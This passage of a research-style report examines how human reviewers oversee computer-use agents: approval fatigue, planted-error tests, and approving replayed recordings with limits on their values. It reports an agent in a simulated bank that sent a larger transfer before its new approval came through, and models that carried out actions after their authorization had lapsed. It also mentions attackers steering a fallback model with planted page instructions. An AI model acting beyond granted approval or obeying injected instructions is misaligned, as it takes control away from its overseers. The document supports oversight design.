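*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the problem worsens over time because overseeing an agent erodes the skills needed to do it. For example, someone who hasn't filed an expense claim by hand for a year may no longer notice a wrong tax code. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews said their coding skills were getting rusty, but that is an anecdote, and the experiments described here are far too short to test the argument.

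### Attempts to make review better

Developers have mostly tried clearer displays and fewer approval requests. With Magentic-UI's checklist, people reviewed faster but caught no more errors, partly because the checklist repeated the agent's own mistakes. A checklist that drew on independent evidence, such as the live contents of the shopping cart, might do better. Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the web page which parts the agent read and which options it considered. This could counteract the narrowing of attention they observed, but they haven't tested it.

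Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, and a larger share of them can involve errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions and 10 errors, a person who reviews everything sees 99 right actions for each wrong one, while a person using the detector that makes 58 requests sees about six. If people grow careless after a run of right actions, shorter runs should help. But a high share of errors isn't enough to make people catch them. Seven in ten of the requests that Yan's participants saw were for actions the user hadn't asked for, and participants still approved almost half of those actions.

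Sandboxes also reduce the number of approval requests, but Anthropic notes that someone has to configure them for each new capability. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would save effort, but it treats no response as approval, so it suits archiving an email better than sending one.

Planted errors are another possible remedy. The software occasionally shows the reviewer a deliberately wrong request, then tells them whether they caught it. It must block the planted action even if the reviewer approves it. Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles this, though they didn't set out to test it as training. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They checked as often as before, but more of their checks addressed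 the right risk.

Everyone received this feedback, so practice alone could have produced the improvement. The feedback also didn't make their confidence more accurate. If caution fades after one success, planting an error every few weeks would achieve little, and planting errors often would add to the approval requests that cause fatigue.

### What to log and how to test for habituation

An organisation that relies on human approval needs to know whether its reviewers still read the requests. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that banks and similar firms state how much autonomy each agent has, as a claim that evidence can refute. At one level, the agent would carry out multi-step tasks, but a person would approve every material action and see exactly which resource it will affect. A firm could no longer claim that level if its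 approval logs showed that reviewers approve requests reflexively.

The proposal also requires a record of the model and its version, the harness, the available tools, the agent's credentials, the person accountable and the dates when this configuration was in use. These details also matter for judging reviewers, because a rise in approvals from 93% to 97% in the week of a model update may mean that the agent has improved. The paper by Hsu and colleagues is a working draft that proposes a framework and does not report results from banks.

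To recognise reflexive acceptance, the log would also have to cover the reviewer's side of each request:

- what the request contained and what the agent was about to do
- how long the person took, and whether they opened any details
- what they decided, and how many requests they had already answered that day
- whether the action later turned out to be right.

Response time is a useful but ambiguous sign of how carefully someone checked, since a familiar £40 payment may need only two seconds. Activity is a worse guide. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who fixed a silent defect went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the two groups. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat informative, but only when compared with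 the same person's other ratings.

A test for habituation would plant errors at random points in the working day and compare how many the reviewer catches early and late. Random placement ensures that the later errors aren't systematically harder. The log should also record how many correct requests the reviewer refuses, because a reviewer who refuses everything in the afternoon would otherwise appear to have improved.

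This is difficult because it requires many planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Anthropic's test, from 17% to 5%, an organisation would need about 100 planted errors early and another 100 late. If one request in 50 contains a planted error, that means 10,000 requests, which would take a reviewer who answers 58 a day more than 170 working days. A large team could answer that many in a week or two, but the result would apply to the team as a whole, not to any one reviewer.

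Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Detection varied so much between Python tasks that a team could get almost any score by choosing errors that are easy or hard to catch. Copying mistakes the agent has made would be better.

### What has not been measured

None of these experiments measures how many wrong clicks or payments get past an approval gate when they are deliberately planted in a live computer-use agent's work. The experiments also don't compare approving a plan with approving single actions when both contain known errors, so it remains unclear whether the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject are the ones that would have gone wrong.

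Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they should be in ordinary use. In the controlled Magentic-UI study, half of the answers were wrong, and in the Python tasks, the agent's code was wrong in four of six. A good agent might make mistakes in 1% of its actions or fewer, and people who almost never see an error may stop looking for them. Supervising several agents at once could make this worse. Mozannar and colleagues expect multitasking to be one of the main benefits of agents and consider people's ability to oversee them the main limit, but they don't measure how detection falls as the number of agents grows.

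The most important gap is how the approval threshold affects the reviewer's detection rate. Lowering the threshold changes the number of requests, the share that are wrong and probably the kind of error the reviewer sees, since a detector flags conspicuous mistakes first. All three changes could affect the detection rate, but the cost rule treats it as fixed. Yan's experiment compares only two request counts, 18 and 10, in a single short session.

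A proper test would randomly assign users of the same computer-use agent to different thresholds for several weeks and plant the same errors for everyone. Researchers would need about 1,500 planted errors at each threshold to have an 80% chance of finding a fall in detection from 60% to 55%, which was enough to change which detector was best in the earlier example.

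## Approving a recording once and asking again when a run departs from it

Reviewers seem to become less attentive over a long series of approval requests, and replay can reduce the number of requests. A person approves a recording once, along with the slot values it may use, and matching runs go ahead without further requests. The agent asks the person again if a step check fails, a value falls outside the approved limits, or the run falls back to the model.

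*How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (2026) calls this level of autonomy conditional automation. In the paper's example, an agent sets a weekday alarm on its own but waits for the user if the clock app requests a new permission.

### What the person approves

For example, an agent might file expense claims on a company website by replaying a recording with 12 steps: open the site, start a claim, choose a category, enter the date, merchant and amount, choose the currency and cost centre, upload the receipt, add a note, open the review page, and submit.

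The reviewer first decides whether the recorded run is worth repeating. A run that ended well may still be a bad one to repeat if it clicked through a warning. Cyberdesk's *Trajectory replay makes computer-use agents faster over time* (2026), a page from a company that sells desktop automation, suggests four questions. Did the run use the expected application and account? Were there unexpected pop-ups, warnings or retries? Is the path part of a stable section of the workflow, or specific to a single record? Where should replay stop and the model take over?

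The reviewer then sets limits on the slots. For the expense recording, these might be $500 per claim, four permitted categories and one submission per receipt. The closest published design is Feng and colleagues' proposed check functions, which can also cover slot values and the number of times a loop repeats.

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent that runs laboratory instruments uses a similar approval. It shows a person one card with the samples it may use, the objective, the method and a limit on injections. Once the person approves it, the software checks each submission against the card instead of asking again. The software also tests a custom method against the instrument's rules before showing the card, so the person doesn't have to spot a method that couldn't run.

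The agent must not be able to edit the recording or its limits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific workflows, lets coding agents change files in the user's project folders without asking. They always need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, because they could otherwise change their own permissions. An approved recording should likewise be kept outside the folders where the agent can change files without asking.

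Approving a recording is riskier than approving a single payment because the approval covers claims that don't exist yet. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) warns that an approval can be reused if it names a session or a tool instead of the exact values. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, describes how a standing rule such as "Allow Always" can avoid this problem. The software stores a scope that covers all of an action's inputs, and derives a separate permission from it for each action. For a claim of $42.10, it would check every value against the scope's limits, then issue a permission to submit that claim once. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, checks of this kind added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

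The whole procedure might look like this:

```
once: a person reviews the recording, its slots and their limits
for each run:
    if the approval has expired, or the recording or software has changed: ask
    if a slot value is outside its limits: ask
    replay the steps, testing the screen at each one
    if a check fails: let the agent continue, but ask before it submits
    read the values back from the review page, and ask if any is wrong
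    submit once
```

### Two hundred expense claims

Suppose the agent files 200 claims in a year. A step check fails in 12 of the runs, and 10 of the claims are for more than $500.

| What needs approval | Requests | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 12 × 200 = 2,400 | 200 minutes |
| Every submission | 200 | 100 minutes |
| The recording, then departures and large amounts | 1 + 12 + 10 = 23 at most | 64 minutes at most |

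The last total is a maximum because a single request can cover a run that both departs from the recording and exceeds $500. The times assume 5 seconds for a single action, 30 seconds for a submission, 20 minutes for the recording, and 2 minutes for each departure or large amount.

Approving the recording once leads to nearly 90% fewer requests than approving every submission, but it reduces the reviewer's time by only about a third, because reviewing the recording takes a while and the remaining requests are the harder ones. On these assumptions, the recording starts to save the reviewer time at the 72nd claim.

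The number of departures may also be higher than twelve. On AndroidWorld, Bai and colleagues' controller took between 82% and 87.5% of its actions from recordings, and the agent chose the rest. If the agent's own actions occurred at random, 80% to 91% of 12-step runs would contain at least one. They probably cluster, and some of the tests changed the task on purpose, so runs of a routine expense form might depart from the recording much less often. But asking the person every time the agent takes over could lead to nearly as many requests as asking them to approve each submission. The software can avoid some of these requests by letting the agent find a moved button without asking, provided that a person still approves anything it submits afterwards.

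### Independent errors and repeated errors

Once the recording is approved, at least 178 of the 200 claims go through without anyone looking at them. The consequences depend on whether errors in different runs are independent. The table compares an agent that works from scratch and errs in 2% of runs with a recording that has a 2% chance of containing a hidden flaw that affects every run.

| In 200 runs | Fresh agent | Recording |
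|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of no errors | 1.8% | 98% |
| Chance of at least one error | 98.2% | 2% |
| Chance of 200 errors | Practically zero | 2% |

If each error costs $50, the average loss is $200 in both cases. The fresh agent will almost certainly cause some loss, but rarely more than $400, whereas the recording will probably cause none but could cost $10,000. The chance that at least one recording has a flaw also grows with the size of the library, reaching 64% for 50 recordings with independent 2% risks.

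Real recordings fall between these extremes, since some of Li's faulty programs failed on every run and others failed only on some runs. Checking a recording when it is stored should lower the 2%, but not to zero.

A repeated error is easier to stop, because finding it once protects all the later runs. This makes the first few results worth reviewing. Let *d* be the chance that the reviewer notices the flaw in any one claim. After *k* claims have passed review, the chance that the recording is flawed is

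$$q_k = \frac{0.02\,(1-d)^k}{0.02\,(1-d)^k + 0.98}$$

Reviewing one more claim before submission saves an expected *q<sub>k</sub>* × *d* × (200 − *k*) × $50. With *d* = 0.6, the figure used in the earlier examples:

| Claims already reviewed | Chance of a hidden flaw | Expected saving from reviewing the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $120 |
| 1 | 0.8% | $48 |
| 2 | 0.3% | $19 |
| 3 | 0.13% | $7.71 |
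| 4 | 0.05% | $3.07 |
| 5 | 0.02% | $1.22 |
| 6 | 0.008% | $0.49 |

If each review costs $1, the first six reviews of a recording are worth doing. They reduce its average number of errors from 4 to about 0.03. Reviewing a fresh agent's first six claims would reduce its average only from 4 to 3.93, because one good claim doesn't make the next more likely to be good. Each review of a fresh agent's claim saves an expected $0.60, however many claims have already passed.

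The calculation assumes that a reviewer who misses the flaw in one claim has a new 60% chance of noticing it in the next. Someone who doesn't know the right tax code will probably miss the flaw all six times. If that always happened, six reviews would work no better than one, and the average would be 1.6 errors. Having a second person review some of the claims, or comparing them with the receipts instead of the agent's account, should help.

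Some flaws appear only in certain claims. If the recording mishandles foreign currencies and 5% of claims use one, there is only a 26% chance that the first six include such a claim, so it makes sense to also review the first claim in each new currency or category.

Sampling later runs is meant to catch faults that begin after the first reviews. If the website changes and every claim starts to go wrong, a reviewer who checks one claim in 20 will notice after about 33 claims on average, and one who checks one in ten will notice after about 17. Over the rest of the year, checking one in 20 adds roughly 10 reviews, and checking one in ten adds roughly 19. The reviewer can check expense claims in batches after submission, as long as the company can still correct a claim before paying it. A recording that makes payments directly would need the review beforehand.

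### When the software changes after approval

An approval can remain in force after the software has changed. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval still applied after something it was based on, such as a script, had changed. An approved recording would have the same weakness if someone edited it later.

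An approval should apply only to one version of the recording and to the conditions under which it works. *AppAgent-Claw*, for example, assumes the same machine, a window in the foreground and a similar layout, and an approval could list all three. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also suggests time limits, a maximum number of uses, and events that cancel an approval, but warns that asking too often leads users to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) recommends writing down in advance which changes invalidate earlier checks.

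Not every change should cancel an approval. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives the example of a $73 refund, under a limit of $80, that also sends a message to an internal helpdesk.

| What changes after approval | What the software should do |
|---|---|
| The dashboard's theme | Keep the approval |
| The refund falls to $50 | Work out the effect again, and go ahead if the approval allows other amounts |
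| The message would go outside the company | Refuse to send it |
| The limit falls to $40 | Refuse the refund |
| A different program runs the workflow | Go ahead only if the original approval allows the replacement |
| The confirmation of the refund gets lost | Check whether the refund went through before sending another |

The software must also find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose a manager approves version 1 of a recording for the old expense form and version 2 for the new form, then withdraws the second approval. A program might wrongly check whether any approval is still in force and, separately, whether any approval is for the new form. Both checks would pass, although no single approval meets both conditions.

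Reviewing the full recording again after each of four updates a year would add 80 minutes to the 64 in the example. A quicker method is to rerun the recording in a sandbox and show the reviewer only the screens and results that differ. Without a sandbox, the software can compare the form's fields and labels, but this won't detect a new rule about who receives the claim.

An update can also lead to many approval requests without lowering the success rate. *SKILL.nb* tested agents that reused procedures learned on GitLab 15, a site for managing code, after a move to GitLab 18. With the old procedures, *SKILL.nb*'s agent completed 111 of 180 tasks, compared with 110 when it learned the new version from scratch. Two rival systems fell from 90 to 70 and from 88 to 62. When a step's code fails its check, *SKILL.nb* can have a model follow written instructions instead. This keeps the procedure useful,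 but a person who approved only the code would then have to approve what the model does.

### Slot values that change what an action does

The same click on "Submit" can have very different effects. If a company pays travel claims monthly and cash advances immediately, changing the category from "Travel" to "Advance" removes the time to catch an error before payment. A limit of 500 that ignores currency would allow 400 Kuwaiti dinars, about $1,300.

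The limits therefore have to cover combinations of values. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, describe a system called VeriSafe Agent that does this for phone apps. It turns the user's request into rules and checks them before a critical action. A rule for the expense claim might be

$$\text{currency}=\text{USD}\ \wedge\ \text{amount}\le 500\ \wedge\ \text{category}=\text{Travel}\ \rightarrow\ \text{Submit}$$

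If any condition on the left is false, VeriSafe Agent blocks the action and reports which condition is false. A combined system could send the claim to a person instead.

Lee and colleagues tested the rules on 300 instructions for 18 apps. They had altered a detail in half of the instructions so that the actions no longer matched. The best configuration missed one of the 150 mismatches and raised four false alarms on the 150 correct instructions. At that rate, 200 correct expense claims would produce about five needless requests for approval.

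To set up VeriSafe Agent, app developers have to define what each relevant screen contains and what each button would change, which typically takes 5 to 10 lines of code per state. The test used commercial apps without available source code, so the researchers labelled the screens by hand. VeriSafe Agent also relies on the agent to mark which actions are critical, and it treats two pieces of text as equal if their meanings are similar enough. With an approved recording, the reviewer can instead mark the submission step in advance. A payment recipient's name should have to match exactly.

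A limit on each claim doesn't limit the total. Two hundred claims of $500 would each stay within the limit but add up to $100,000. Wang keeps a shared budget separate from the ceiling on each refund. A monthly limit on total expenses would do the same here, though it would delay some legitimate claims in an expensive month.

When a value is out of range, the software also has to hold the action until the person answers. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated bank, describes an agent that had approval to transfer $43,650. The agent found evidence for releasing $51,800 and asked for a new approval. It saw that the request was still pending but sent the larger amount anyway. The manager approved that amount about three minutes later, but the attempt scored zero because the agent had sent the money before getting approval.

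### Departures that the checks miss

The person learns of a departure only if a check detects it. EchoPath's start test wrongly accepted 11 of 50 unsuitable screens, so it caught 78% of them. If the expense checks caught departures at the same rate, the 12 they detected would suggest about three more that they missed. The expense checks' real rate could be higher or lower, since EchoPath's test covered only starting screens.

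Some departures don't show on the screen. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives an example in which a person approves the payment of invoice 4711 and the company then blocks the vendor. The payment form may look the same as before. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties an approval to the target, the value and the current state of the task, so blocking the vendor cancels the approval.

For the expense claim, the software can read the amount, category and currency back from the review page, then check in the company's records that the employee and the cost centre are still active. Reading one page adds little time. The connection to company records is more expensive, and an old desktop application may not support one. Without it, the company relies more on checking a sample of later claims.

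### When the agent takes over

When a replay fails a check, a model usually takes over and finishes the task. If the recording's approval still applies, one unexpected pop-up can let the model submit a claim that nobody has reviewed. An attacker who controls part of a page could cause a failure deliberately, then steer the model with planted instructions.

The approval should therefore end when the fallback begins. The agent can keep filling in the form, since it can still correct the fields, but it must ask before submitting. The request should show where the run left the recording and what the agent has done since. The web agent in *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of explanation. After a failed check, it retries the step up to three times, then calls the user and explains where it failed, why, and which of its actions led to the failure. Retrying a date field is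 reasonable, but retrying "Submit" is dangerous because the claim may have gone through even if the confirmation page didn't load.

The restriction has to cover every route to the expense system. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends that no script or second agent be able to bypass an approval by reaching the same resource another way. If using the website requires approval after a fallback, so does connecting directly to the expense database.

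Instructions alone aren't enough to make an agent ask again when the facts behind an approval change. Santos-Grueiro stated the authorization rule in the prompts of five models, then changed those facts while the models worked. Without a notice of the change, all five usually went ahead with the action. Timely notices prevented nearly all of the unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer of those by Qwen and Gemma.

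A service that checks approvals itself doesn't rely on the model to respect them. In a set of coding tasks, a service without such a check accepted all 12 attempts to publish after the approval had been withdrawn, while a protected service accepted none. In 11 of the 12 protected cases, the agents published to a staging site instead, which the instructions allowed as an alternative. A blocked expense agent could similarly save the claim as a draft. The main drawback is that the claim waits until someone reads it.

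A fallback can also change the recording itself. For example, Li's PreAct can replace a program with a new one, and *ReUseIt* can add the user's guidance to its workflow. The earlier approval should not cover either change. *SKILL.nb* labels its procedures provisional, released or retired, and a company could keep a new version provisional until a person has reviewed it. Showing only the changed steps would shorten that review, but a small change, such as removing a check, can matter a lot.

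### Tests of the combination

Apparently no one has published a controlled test of replay combined with approval of the recording. In such a test, one group would approve a recording and its limits, another would approve each submission, and the same errors would be planted for both groups.

Developers of existing products offer little evidence about this approach. Cyberdesk recommends manually approving recordings but gives no error rates or review times. OpenAI's documentation for Record & Replay doesn't mention requiring users to approve the finished skill or asking them again when a run departs from it.

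*SKILL.nb* shows that automatic checks can reduce regressions caused by updates to stored procedures. In a test on 258 difficult web tasks, the regression rate was 3.3% with the checks and 18.6% without them. The paper presents the checks as a replacement for human oversight, so the result doesn't show how well a person would judge a recording. VeriSafe Agent's accuracy test didn't include human approval either.

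*ReUseIt* comes closest to this approach because it combines a reusable workflow with checks that call a person. On 15 tasks, the agent succeeded 24.2% of the time without a workflow and 70.1% with one. When it kept the checks but had to work out its own retries, it succeeded 50.1% of the time. All 15 tasks involved finding information, so none tested whether the agent would stop before a payment or a submission. A model judged the results, and a person agreed with it on 78% of a sample of 45.

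Liu and colleagues also asked nine people to diagnose recorded runs and suggest corrections. The participants gave nine pieces of guidance for runs that used the workflow, compared with 17 each for runs that used only a plan and runs that used neither. Adding their guidance to the workflow raised its success rate only slightly, from 86.5% to 87.0%. The participants weren't approving a recording in advance, and they knew some of the runs might have failed.
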